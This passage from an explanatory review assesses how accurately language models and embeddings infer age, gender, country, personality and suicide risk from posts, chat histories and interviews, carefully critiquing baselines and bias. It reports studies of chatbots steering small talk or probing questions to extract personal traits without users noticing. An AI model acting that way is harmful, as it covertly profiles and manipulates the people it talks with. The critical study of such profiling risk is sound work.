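These numbers make the inference look more accurate than it is. With two groups of equal size, always giving the same answer yields a macro-F1 of 0.33, and guessing at random yields about 0.50. Agarwalla and Sayer tried to balance the groups but could not always do so. Where they succeeded, a lift of 0.25 means a macro-F1 of about 0.58, so a prediction from one comment is only slightly better than random guessing.

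The forum made a large difference. For being under 25, the lift was 0.44 in a forum about bipolar disorder, 0.26 in one for transgender men and 0.15 in one for vegans. This works out to a macro-F1 of nearly 0.78 in the first forum and no better than a coin flip in the last. Gender was hard to predict in forums about feminism, which surprised the researchers. This is probably because everyone there discusses the same subject, so the subject doesn't help distinguish men from women.

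Agarwalla and Sayer do not say that they split their data by author, so author leakage may account for some of the difference between forums.

*PANDORA Talks* (2020), which introduced a Reddit dataset, also examined which users a gender classifier got wrong. The classifier was trained on a separate set of about 25,000 Reddit users with over 30 million comments in total. The women it misclassified were about a year younger on average than the women it classified correctly.

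### Asking a chat model

All the methods described so far need people with labelled traits at some stage. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a general chat model could infer traits without them. They gave GPT-4 the comments of 520 Reddit users, about 11 each, and asked it to infer eight personal attributes. In one of their illustrations, a commenter complains about getting stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre.

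GPT-4's first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its first three guesses was correct for 95.2%. Smaller models did worse. Llama-2 reached 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

| Attribute | First guess correct | Profiles with a usable label (of 520) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 279 |
| Place of birth | 92.7% | 41 |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 165 |
| Location | 86.2% | 232 |
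| Age | 78.3% | 120 |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 74 |
| Education | 67.8% | 115 |
| Income | 62.5% | 40 |

Staab and colleagues inferred the Reddit users' attributes by reading each profile, sometimes with the help of a search engine, and kept only the labels they were fairly certain of. The users did not supply any labels themselves. The comments also came from 381 forums chosen because people were likely to reveal these attributes there. The 78.3% for age therefore means that GPT-4 agreed with a human reader on 94 of the 120 profiles that had an age label. The other 400 people have no age label, so GPT-4's accuracy on them is unknown.

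The researchers spent about 112 hours on the labelling, and they estimate that the model is 240 times faster and costs one hundredth as much.

They also tested a chatbot that steers a conversation towards personal details while appearing to make small talk. In 224 simulated conversations, with GPT-4 playing both sides, it correctly inferred the user's sex 68% of the time, location 60% of the time and age 50% of the time.

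### What newer models achieve

Later studies have better labels, but their results are mixed. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested inference on 208 real Reddit users who had displayed their age and sex beside their usernames. Comments that directly revealed either trait were removed, leaving about 450 per person. Staab and colleagues' method, run with GPT-4o, recovered 94.8% of the age and sex labels for the 143 users on whom every tested method had finished. The scoring was lenient because an estimated age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

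Their own method was less accurate, at 80.8% for age and 88.5% for sex across all 208 people, but it links every inference to particular posts. A typical inference cited about 3% of a person's posts. From those posts alone, GPT-4o could recover 51.9% of the labels, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Averaging 450 comments into a user embedding dilutes a single revealing one, whereas a chat model can find it.

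With very little text, some models are only about as accurate as random guessing. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, gave six models three short exam answers about happiness, written by a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right, Gemini 3.1 Pro 76% and GPT-5.6 Sol 63%. Grok 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V4 scored between 23% and 35%, compared with 33% for random matching, yet their average stated confidence was 73% to 88%.

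The 17-year-old had written formally and hedged a lot, so the weaker models usually attributed his answer to one of the adults. When Lee removed the three options and asked for an age, even the best model guessed within three years of 17 in only a third of attempts. Lee chose these texts because they defy expectations, and all of the more than 1,000 sessions used the same three answers. The experiment therefore shows a kind of mistake that models can make, but not how common it is.

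Single conversations with a chatbot also reveal little about a user's demographic traits. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, asked Kimi K2.6 to infer users' traits from 7,481 individual conversations. It beat the baseline, which always names the largest group, on only two of seven traits, gender (F1 of 58.6 against 49.8) and English proficiency (70.4 against 58.9). It scored slightly below the baseline on age, ethnicity, religion and marital status, and far below it on education (33.0 against 59.7). The model named the largest groups too often, especially men, people aged 18 to 34 and native speakers.

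Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained linear predictors on the internal activations of two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, which is close to the embedding method. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data. The predictors usually beat both guessing baselines in the models' later layers, but their macro-F1 mostly stayed below 0.3.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports a stronger result from a similar source. The researchers predicted the ages of 300 authors from 8,192 numbers sampled from a Qwen model's running memory, without access to the text. The average error was 6.6 years, compared with 11.3 for always guessing the median age. However, the authors in this benchmark are synthetic and may well write more stereotypically for their age than real people do, which would make the task easier.

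### ChatGPT histories without the self-descriptions

Testing inference on complete chat histories better reflects the data companies hold. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected full ChatGPT histories from 1,057 paid volunteers: 456 in India, 206 in Nigeria, 205 in Brazil and 190 in Pakistan. A survey and the recruitment platform's records supplied each volunteer's age, gender and country.

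Of the 1.24 million messages that donors uploaded, 34.5% contained personal information, most of it incidental. A quarter of those messages were about jobs or education and nearly a fifth about habits, while only 1.5% were mainly about the user's age and 0.3% about gender.

Zaman and Garimella then used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to flag every message in which users described themselves by age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, such as "As a single mother". They removed those messages and had the same model guess each user's traits from the rest and explain its reasoning in two or three sentences. For comparison, they trained a conventional classifier, XGBoost, on word frequencies, topics and measures of style. The scores are weighted F1, which counts each group in proportion to its size.

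| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | XGBoost | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket (18–24, 25–34, 35–44, 45+) | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The chat model's lead over XGBoost on country and gender is impressive because only XGBoost was trained on these people's data. The two performed almost equally well on age.

The country score partly reflects the language people wrote in. If every Brazilian wrote in Portuguese, a rule that labelled Portuguese writers as Brazilian and everyone else as Indian would score about 0.49, nearly as high as XGBoost. Llama's main achievement was distinguishing Indians, Nigerians and Pakistanis, whose text was often in English.

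Removing the self-descriptions did not make the histories anonymous. How much it helped is unknown, because Zaman and Garimella did not report the same test on unfiltered histories. In 2023, Staab and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy before and after a commercial tool deleted names, places, dates and numbers. Accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. The tool removed the plain statements but left most of the indirect evidence, so accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on the attributes that annotators had found easiest to spot, but only from 69% to 62% on the hardest.

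Zaman and Garimella also gave the model progressively longer portions of each history. When its final answer for gender or country was correct, it had typically settled on that answer within the first 5% of the messages, while age took a median of 70%. The gender figure may partly reflect a tendency to guess male, since a model that assumed everyone was male would identify every man immediately. The model did need less text for men than for women, on average 21% of the history compared with 37%.

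### Four stereotypes behind the errors

Llama's accuracy varied by demographic group. It correctly identified 89% of the 697 men but only 181 of the 360 women. It labelled 165 women as men and 56 men as women, and gave no usable answer for 14 women. It put 69% of users aged 18 to 24 in the correct age group, compared with 35% of those aged 35 to 44 and none of the 59 who were 45 or older. It correctly identified the country of 95% of the Indian users, 81% of the Brazilians, 75% of the Nigerians and 53% of the Pakistanis.

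Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations to find out why, and four associations kept recurring.

- Technical subjects suggested a man. Questions about Linux, programming, cybersecurity or finance led to the answer "male".
- Technical skill suggested a Westerner. The explanations cited the expertise of Nigerian and Pakistani professionals as a reason to place them in the United States or Britain.
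- Fluent English suggested an American, unless the user mentioned a local currency or used local slang. Brazilians were largely safe from this because they wrote in Portuguese.
- Modern interests suggested youth. Users over 45 who discussed 3D modelling software, for example, ended up in a younger bracket.

The error counts are better evidence than the explanations, which are weak by themselves. Llama got the country wrong, or gave no usable answer, for 200 people. It placed 98 of them in the United States and 15 in the United Kingdom, although nobody in the study lived in either.

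Some of the other errors could arise without any stereotype. Two thirds of the volunteers were men and only 6% were 45 or older, so "a young man" is the safest guess when someone's messages are ambiguous. The sample's makeup doesn't explain why the model mistook 113 people for Americans or Britons. Those errors seem to come from expectations it learned from mostly Western text.

Other models have similar biases. Kimi overpredicted men and young adults, and the weaker models in Lee's test treated formal writing as a sign of adulthood. Such models easily identify people who fit these patterns but mislabel those who don't, and the wrong labels may look as confident as the correct ones.

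### Search and viewing histories

Religion, education, income and voting have much thinner evidence than age and gender. Cutler and Kulis (2018), in *Inferring Human Traits From Facebook Statuses*, already included religion, race and political identification among 20 traits that they predicted from posts. Zaman and Garimella compared several sources for the same people. Of their Indian volunteers, 212 also donated their Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube viewing history, and answered questions about religion, education, monthly income and their vote in the 2024 general election. Llama made its guesses from each source separately, with these weighted F1 scores:

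| Source | Age bracket | Gender | Religion | Education | Monthly income | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Google searches | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| YouTube searches | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| YouTube viewing | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

YouTube searches predicted religion best, probably because people search there for prayers, rituals and readings of scripture. ChatGPT conversations are longer and contain more context about people's studies and opinions, which is consistent with their being the best predictor of education and voting. Viewing history was the weakest source for five of the six traits, since people watch many videos they didn't choose and often share a screen with their family.

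Income was hard to infer from any source. Well-off people mostly search for ordinary things, and students look up expensive products and professional qualifications. Voting choice had only three options (the ruling party, the main opposition or another party), so 0.52 is a poor score for predicting it.

Several of the higher scores are less impressive than they look. There were 174 men and 38 women, so answering "male" for everyone would score 0.74 on gender. The model missed between 39% and 53% of the women, depending on the source, and identified nobody over 45 from any source. The comparison has no such baseline for religion. If 80% of the volunteers were Hindu, roughly the national share, answering "Hindu" every time would score 0.71, the same score the model got from the ChatGPT histories. With 212 people, the difference between 0.88 and 0.90 amounts to about four people.

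### Who the figures leave out

Nearly all the gender results above come from data with two categories. *Gender identity and lexical variation in social media* (2012) reached 88.0% accuracy from word counts alone by sorting people into men and women. Ganesan and colleagues' Facebook data had only these two categories. Zaman and Garimella's records did too, because the recruitment platform offered no others. Liu and colleagues had three non-binary participants but left them out of the gender analysis, and they call the binary a "limited and problematic" sense of gender. A two-category classifier gets every non-binary person wrong, but these errors don't lower the reported accuracy because the test data leaves those people out. Transgender people may be in the samples, but none of these studies reports accuracy for them separately.

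The samples are also self-selected in ways that probably inflate the measured accuracy. The Facebook volunteers were young and mostly American. The Reddit labels come from people who chose to display their age or gender next to their name, and who may also write more openly about themselves. Staab and colleagues chose forums because people reveal a lot about themselves there. Zaman and Garimella's volunteers were younger, more technically skilled and more fluent in English than their countries' populations, which the researchers think may have made them easier to profile. But having a technical job evidently made women harder to profile, and fluent English did the same for people in Pakistan.

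The British essays are the main exception because they come from a representative sample of one generation, but they support claims only about 11-year-olds in 1969. There is almost no evidence on older people. Ganesan and colleagues left out Facebook users over 65 because there were too few, and Zaman and Garimella's oldest age bracket had 59 people.

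## Personality traits: how accurate the inference is

Text reveals much less about personality than about age or gender. Correlations for age reach 0.7 or 0.8 when people have written enough, but most studies of the Big Five find correlations between 0.1 and 0.4. The few much higher figures usually result from how the researchers split their data or what they asked people to talk about.

### Embeddings on Facebook posts

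Ganesan and colleagues predicted two of the five traits. With 500 labelled Facebook users, the adjusted correlations were 0.346 for extraversion and 0.384 for openness. The adjustment assumes that random noise widens the spread of each score by a factor of 1/√reliability, where reliability is the share of score variation that comes from the true values.

Multiplying by 0.73, as before, gives the raw correlations. The median formula then converts each correlation into the chance of placing a person in the correct half of the population.

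| Trait | Labelled users | Adjusted r | Raw r | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 100 | 0.189 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Extraversion | 500 | 0.346 | 0.25 | 58% |
| Openness | 100 | 0.248 | 0.18 | 56% |
| Openness | 500 | 0.384 | 0.28 | 59% |

Noise is a minor reason for these low numbers. A perfect relation between language and extraversion would still show a raw correlation of 0.73.

Suppose Sam's estimated extraversion is one standard deviation above average, higher than that of 84% of people. At a raw correlation of 0.25, the best guess for Sam's questionnaire score is only a quarter of a standard deviation above average, higher than that of 60% of people. There is a 95% chance that Sam's score falls between the 5th and 98th percentiles, a range nearly as wide as it would be without the estimate.

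As with age, the choice of encoder barely affected accuracy. With non-negative matrix factorization instead of PCA, the adjusted correlation for extraversion was 0.283 for RoBERTa and 0.278 for BERT.

### Reddit posts and familiar authors

Maharjan and colleagues report far higher accuracy on Reddit posts, with an AUC of 0.82 or 0.83 for every trait when they used OpenAI's small embedding model. They split each trait at the median and trained a small neural network to tell high from low. If the estimates and the true scores both follow a normal distribution, an AUC for a median split converts to a correlation:

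AUC = 0.5 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2).

By this formula, a correlation of 0.25 gives an AUC of 0.61, and an AUC of 0.82 needs a correlation of 0.68. Two different questionnaires for the same trait correlate at about 0.70. An AUC of 0.82 from single Reddit posts, which average 90 words, is therefore hard to believe. It would mean that one post reveals a trait almost as well as a second questionnaire does, and far better than the thousand or more words per person that Ganesan and colleagues had.

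Author leakage would explain this result. The paper doesn't mention keeping each author's posts together, and a random split would put about 480 of a typical author's 600 posts in the training set, all with the same label.

In that case, accuracy on people outside the training data could be as low as 0.5. The comparison between encoders is less reliable too, because a better encoder also makes authors easier to recognize. Repeating the test would take little work, since it needs only the same embeddings and a split by author, but the test set would then include only about 157 of the 1,568 people.

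The labels come from different online tests and take three forms: 520,065 posts have scores, 268,189 have percentiles and 145,848 have numbers based on verbal descriptions. A score of 40 out of 100 isn't the same as the 40th percentile, so part of each label reflects which test a person took.

Maharjan and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to rate the same posts without training. They report that the embedding method had 45% lower error, but the reduction was 31%, from an average squared error of 766 for GPT-4o to 527 for embeddings. The 45% is how much higher GPT-4o's error was. On the 0–100 scale, the typical error was 23 points for embeddings and 28 for GPT-4o. If the scores were evenly spread, always answering 50 would give a typical error of about 29, so GPT-4o's ratings were barely better than that. The prompt may partly explain this result. They told GPT-4o to evaluate a person's responses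 to five questions, although the texts were Reddit posts, and to rate each trait from 1 to 5.

### Chat models on Facebook posts

A chat model used zero-shot isn't trained on labelled people, so author leakage can't inflate its accuracy. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, took 1,000 adults from the myPersonality data who had completed a 100-item questionnaire and posted at least 200 status updates. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each person's latest 200 updates in batches of 20, asked for a rating from 1 to 5 on each trait, and repeated every request three times. Averaged over batches and repeats, the ratings had a mean correlation of 0.29 with self-reports (0.31 for GPT-4 and 0.27 for GPT-3.5).

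This is slightly better than the embedding method's results with 500 labelled people from the same source. GPT-4 reached 0.32 for extraversion and 0.33 for openness, compared with 0.25 and 0.28 for the embeddings. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4, because everyone in its sample had filled in the long questionnaire, while some of Ganesan and colleagues' users had answered as few as 20 items. A model trained on enough labels still does better than GPT-4. Peters and Matz cite an earlier one, trained on Facebook posts to infer personality, that averaged 0.37.

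More text improved accuracy only slightly. Most correlations were close to their maximum well before the 200th update, and a single batch of 20 updates, about 340 words, was enough to reach a large part of that maximum. The correlation for conscientiousness levelled off first.

For 68 of the users, a Facebook friend had also filled in a ten-item questionnaire about them. The friends' ratings correlated with the self-reports at 0.30 on average, and Peters and Matz conclude that the models are on par with human observers. But 0.30 is a weak benchmark, because people who know each other well typically agree at about 0.50. With only 68 users, the true correlation could also plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.50.

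The models also exaggerated differences between men and women. Women scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher than men on agreeableness in the questionnaire, but about 0.9 higher in GPT-4's ratings. GPT-4 also rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted, although the self-reports showed no such differences, and it missed the largest real difference, which was that women reported more neuroticism. The correlations were about the same for women and men, so the ratings rank people equally well within each gender. But a man and a woman who gave identical answers about their agreeableness could still receive quite different estimates.

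The evidence of age bias is weaker. GPT-3.5 made larger errors for the older half of the sample on openness and conscientiousness but smaller ones on agreeableness, and GPT-4 showed no difference. The average age was 24, so "older" mostly means people in their late twenties and thirties.

### Interviews and spoken diaries

Two groups of researchers have since tested chat models on speech, with opposite results.

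*Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?* (Zhu, Jin and Coifman, 2025) uses the 555 interviews already described, 518 of which have valid questionnaire scores. The interviewers asked about daily activities, a difficult experience, ways of coping, and a recent bad and good event. The questionnaire has only two items per trait. The researchers prompted GPT-4.1 mini, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and a DeepSeek model to rate the traits. The highest correlation between these ratings and the questionnaire scores was 0.25, for conscientiousness. When the researchers asked the models to answer the ten questionnaire items instead, the highest correlation was 0.27, for "tends to be lazy".

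GPT-4.1 mini correctly classified people as low, moderate or high on openness in 42% of cases, and was within one category in 90%. The 90% figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because with three categories a model that always answered "moderate" would be within one category every time. The models mostly erred in one direction, placing nearly 300 too many people in the high category for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

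*Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) then tested embeddings and fine-tuning on the same interviews. The table compares the resulting correlations with GPT-4's on Facebook posts.

| Trait | GPT-4, Facebook posts | GPT-4.1 mini, interviews | OpenAI small embeddings, interviews | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, interviews (best of three settings) |
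|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Extraversion | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.29 | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.24 |

The embedding results are statistically indistinguishable from zero, because with about 104 people in the test set, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.19 to be significant. The last column overstates accuracy, because picking the best of three settings on a small test set favors results that are high by chance. For conscientiousness, the three settings gave correlations of 0.22, 0.14 and −0.10.

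GPT-4 inferred conscientiousness less accurately than any other trait from Facebook posts, but GPT-4.1 mini inferred it most accurately from interviews, so no trait is easiest to infer in general. People who describe their work and how they cope with trouble probably reveal more about their diligence than about their social life, and an interview with one speaker shows little of how that person behaves around others.

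These embedding results also contradict the earlier ones from *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*, by an overlapping team. That study used the same 518 people, the same OpenAI encoder and the same kind of regression, but reached 0.48 for conscientiousness and 0.45 for agreeableness, compared with 0.07 and 0.12 here. Chance rarely produces differences this large, even between two small test sets.

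The strength of the ridge penalty may be the cause. OpenAI's embeddings have a length of 1, so each of the 1,536 numbers is tiny, and a penalty of 1 heavily shrinks the weights on most directions. The 2026 alignment study first rescaled every number to the same spread. This makes the values so much larger that the same penalty would have almost no effect, leaving 1,536 weights almost unconstrained with only 414 people to train on. If the researchers kept a penalty of 1, the default in common software, poor results on new people would be expected. Still, the true accuracy of embeddings on these interviews is uncertain, and the higher figures may come partly from detecting which of the five original studies a person came from.

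Wright and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Nature Human Behaviour* in March 2026. They tested chat models on streams of thought and video diaries. In both samples, the models' scores agreed with self-reports at least as closely as earlier research had found for ratings by other people, repeated short surveys during daily life, and purpose-built models. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental-health outcomes. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, these outcomes included whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. This is stronger evidence than agreement with a questionnaire alone, because a diagnosis doesn't depend on how people rate their own personality.

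The university's press release says that the models often matched people's self-ratings better than friends or relatives did, but later says that the study did not test the models against friends or relatives. The abstract lists agreement between self-ratings and others' ratings among its "established benchmarks", so the comparison is probably with published figures for people outside the study. The claim that AI knows someone better than their family does goes beyond this evidence.

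### Why the results disagree

Chance could explain some of the gap, but not the near-zero correlations on three of the five traits. Wright and colleagues had just over 160 people in two samples. If each sample had about 80, a measured correlation of 0.40 would be compatible with a true value from 0.20 to 0.57. The interview results are more precise because they come from 518 people. Their range is 0.17 to 0.33 for the best-predicted trait and −0.05 to 0.13 for extraversion.

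**Questionnaire length** matters more. A score from two items is noisier than one from twenty. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of a questionnaire after a change in length. If k is the ratio of the new length to the old and ρ is the old reliability,

new reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

If the 20 items per trait in Peters and Matz's questionnaire had a reliability of 0.90, cutting them to two, a tenth as many, would lower it to 0.47. The expected correlation would then be multiplied by √(0.47/0.90), or 0.73, so GPT-4's average of 0.31 on Facebook posts would drop to about 0.22. GPT-4.1 mini's average on the interviews was 0.10. On these assumptions, the short questionnaire accounts for a little under half of the difference between the two studies.

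Averaging several models reduces errors that the models don't share. If seven models each correlate at 0.35 with self-reports and at 0.7 with one another, their average correlates with self-reports at 0.35 × √(7 / (1 + 6 × 0.7)), or 0.41. This gain is worthwhile and fits Wright and colleagues' finding that the average did best, but averaging can't raise a correlation from 0.10 to 0.40. Asking one model repeatedly helps even less, because it tends to give the same wrong answers each time. In the 2025 interview study, three runs of GPT-4o mini on 50 people agreed closely, with coefficients from 0.81 to 1.00.

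**The prompt** may matter a little. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025), in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*, found that GPT-4o estimated traits better when it first answered the questionnaire items as the person would. Wright and colleagues' models also answered personality questions this way. But GPT-4.1 mini did the same with the interviews and still failed to predict most items. For "is outgoing, sociable", all three models had correlations slightly below zero.

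Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. The 2025 interview study found no benefit, but both prompts printed in the paper include the same three reasoning steps, so it was a weak test. The 2026 study compared a step-by-step prompt with a plain one, and the average correlation was 0.10 without reasoning and 0.08 with it.

**The type of text** is the best-supported explanation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, 2024), people talked with a GPT-4 chatbot whose instructions varied by condition, and the model then estimated their traits. The table gives the average correlation with self-reports and the range across the five traits.

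| Chatbot's instructions | Average r | Range over traits | Correct half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw out information about personality | 0.44 | 0.25 to 0.64 | 65% |
| Draw it out with more emphasis on natural conversation | 0.22 | 0.07 to 0.37 | 57% |
| Act as a helpful assistant, as ChatGPT does by default | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.21 | 54% |

The same model was nearly four times as accurate when its questions probed for personality traits. This agrees with Chawota and colleagues' finding that writing tasks designed to bring out a trait work better than generic ones. Participants found the probing chatbot as natural and pleasant as the more conversational one, so people may not notice when a conversation reveals more about them than usual.

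The interview answers were mostly accounts of events, which probably reveal less about a person than a stream of thought does. The first question was about daily activities, which may be why the first 100 words of a transcript were almost useless for prediction, with most correlations below 0.06. With a thousand words, the correlations were about 0.22 for agreeableness and 0.21 for conscientiousness. The full transcripts, which averaged nearly 3,000 words, did no better.

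Preparing the interviews may also have removed evidence of personality. The researchers converted the transcripts to lower case, deleted the punctuation and cut repeated words and filler phrases. Hesitation and rambling could help a model infer neuroticism or extraversion, and text without punctuation is harder for any model to read.

Models can infer personality from interviews with some accuracy. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites a model trained on over three million job-interview transcripts that predicted six traits, in a model related to the Big Five, with an average correlation of 0.37 and a correlation of 0.45 for openness. Job interviewers ask people to describe how they behave, and the training set was thousands of times larger than a dataset of 518.

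Chat models can probably infer personality from open-ended speech, as Wright and colleagues report, but they probably often fail on ordinary accounts of events, as the interview studies report. Accuracy depends mainly on whether people are writing or talking about themselves in a way that reveals personality. For judging profiling risk, the interview studies' low accuracy is the better guide to routine text, while the higher accuracy in Wright and colleagues' study is the better guide to diaries, therapy-style conversations and chatbots that ask probing questions.

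### ChatGPT histories

Most people's chatbot conversations resemble the helpful-assistant condition, but some are much more personal. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected the real ChatGPT histories of 668 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who also took a standard personality test. The histories contained 62,090 chats, or about 93 per person. The researchers sorted the chats by topic and fine-tuned RoBERTa to place users in one of three classes on each trait.

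Accuracy was better than random in multiple cases, but not in all. The researchers single out extraversion, where accuracy on chats about relationships and personal reflection was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one in three, accuracy was 48%, about the same as the 49% for someone who knows the person well. The extraversion result is the most favourable from many combinations of trait and topic, and the highest of many noisy results tends to be partly luck.

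Press reports led with a larger number. *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) gives accuracy of up to 61%. This figure is very hard to interpret without the baseline. If the three classes were equal in size, random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and 61% would be remarkably high, because even two questionnaires for the same trait put people in the same third only 58% of the time. But the classes are probably unequal. If the middle class covered everyone within one standard deviation of the average, it would contain 68% of people, so a model that always answered "medium" would be 68% accurate.

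The reports also disagree about which traits were easiest to predict. Desmarais lists agreeableness and emotional stability as the best predicted and conscientiousness as the worst. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest. Emotional stability is neuroticism reversed, so the reports differ only on agreeableness and extraversion. They could both be correct if one used the highest accuracy and the other the largest gain over the baseline, since these can point to different traits when the classes are unequal. The gain is the relevant measure of what a chat history reveals, and the paper's own example of a gain is for extraversion.

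Both outlets report that longer histories gave better predictions. Longer text also improved predictions on Facebook, although the benefit faded after a few hundred words. Longer chat histories may instead help because someone who mostly asks for help with spreadsheets will, over enough months, also ask about personal matters, such as a quarrel with a sister.

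## Suicide risk and other mental-health states: how accurate the inference is

Published scores for inferring mental health from text range from a correlation of 0.06 to an AUC of 0.95. Differences between models explain little of that range and matter less than the label being predicted, which may be a stranger's opinion of a post, the name of the forum where it appeared, a questionnaire score or a doctor's diagnosis.

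### The CLPsych 2019 competition

Ganesan and colleagues took their suicide-risk data from a competition that Zirikly and colleagues ran for the 2019 Workshop on Computational Linguistics and Clinical Psychology (CLPsych). The data cover 621 people who posted in the Reddit forum SuicideWatch, which is also open to people worried about someone else. The organisers gave the teams 496 people for training and kept 125 for testing. Crowd workers had rated each person's risk on four levels, using written guidance on what to look for in the person's thoughts, feelings, plans and circumstances. "Severe" meant that the rater believed the person was likely to attempt suicide soon.

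Fifteen teams entered at least one of three tasks. Task A provided only the SuicideWatch posts, about two per person. Task B added everything else the same people had written on Reddit, on average more than 130 posts each, in forums on topics such as accounting and skincare. Task C hid the SuicideWatch posts and added an equal-sized group of Reddit users who had never posted there. This task imitated screening people who have agreed to monitoring but have not said that anything is wrong, such as new mothers at risk of depression.

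*Suicide Risk Assessment with Multi-level Dual-Context Language and BERT* (Matero, Idnani and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that did best on Task B. The system ran the body and title of every post through BERT, which gave 768 numbers for each. It then compressed these to 50 for the body and 20 for the title using non-negative matrix factorization, a relative of PCA that builds each embedding only by adding components.

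They also kept the SuicideWatch posts apart from the rest, because these make up under 2% of the posts in Task B and would have had almost no effect on a plain average over all of a person's posts. Each person had one set of numbers for their writing in the forum and another for their writing elsewhere, and a logistic regression used both. This version reached a macro-F1 of 0.50 on the test users, compared with 0.40 for BERT embeddings of the forum posts alone in Task A.

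The team's official entry scored 0.46, below the unofficial version's 0.50. It combined BERT with topics and with estimates of each person's mood and personality. On held-out parts of the training data, the official entry was ahead, by 0.47 to 0.43. The test set has only 13 low-risk users, and classifying one more of them correctly would raise the macro-F1 by about 0.02, so the true difference between the two versions could easily be zero.

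Ganesan and colleagues started from Matero and colleagues' method and applied it to Task A with four encoders. With 100 training users, BERT and RoBERTa both scored 0.36. With 500, BERT scored 0.47 and RoBERTa 0.43. These scores are probably a little low because the researchers drew each training sample at random with replacement, so a sample of 500 from a pool of 496 contains only about 315 different people.

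### What a macro-F1 of 0.47 means

Systems with a macro-F1 near 0.5 can have very different F1 scores at different levels of risk. The table shows the F1 at each level for the official winner of Task A, Matero and colleagues' official entry in Task B, and a rule that labels everybody severe. The winner of Task A combined several neural networks with an older kind of classifier.

| Rated risk | Test users | Winner, Task A | Matero and colleagues, Task B | Always "severe" |
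|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Low | 13 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Moderate | 28 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Severe | 52 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Macro-F1 | | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.15 |

The Task A winner did worse on severe risk than the rule that ignores the text. It won because it was much better at recognising people at no risk, and macro-F1 weights every risk level equally. A crisis service would probably prefer Matero and colleagues' system, which finished third in Task A and first in Task B.

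Zirikly and colleagues also merged the levels into two groups. Their "urgent" score measures how well a system separates moderate and severe risk from the rest. They describe the results as strong, with a best F1 of 0.86, but flagging everyone would score 0.78 because 80 of the 125 test users were in the urgent group. The official winner of Task A also scored 0.78. Systems were better at separating people at no risk from everyone else, with a best F1 of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for flagging everyone.

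Most teams' systems often rated people as severe when the readers had rated them as moderate, a distinction the readers themselves found hard to make. Several false alarms were people asking for advice about a friend or relative. Their posts contain the same words as those of people at risk, and an averaged embedding doesn't reliably capture who the words are about.

A score of 0.47 against crowd workers could understate or overstate a model's agreement with clinicians. If the crowd workers' mistakes were random, the model would partly average them out in training, and its agreement with clinicians could be higher than the score suggests. If the mistakes were systematic, the model would learn them, and its agreement could be lower. Crowd workers tended to err towards higher risk, so at least some of their mistakes were systematic.

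Even perfect agreement with clinicians would not show that a model can predict suicide attempts or deaths. Matero and colleagues found that rated risk correlated weakly and positively (0.14) with how typical of women a person's language was. They point out that most people who attempt suicide are women, but nearly 80% of those who die by suicide are men. A model that learned to raise its estimate for women would therefore match the pattern of attempts but not of deaths. Rated risk also correlated at about 0.32 with depression, anxiety, anger and neuroticism, but the researchers had estimated all of these from the same people's writing. The result shows that readers reasonably rate distressed language as risky, but it adds no independent evidence about the writers.

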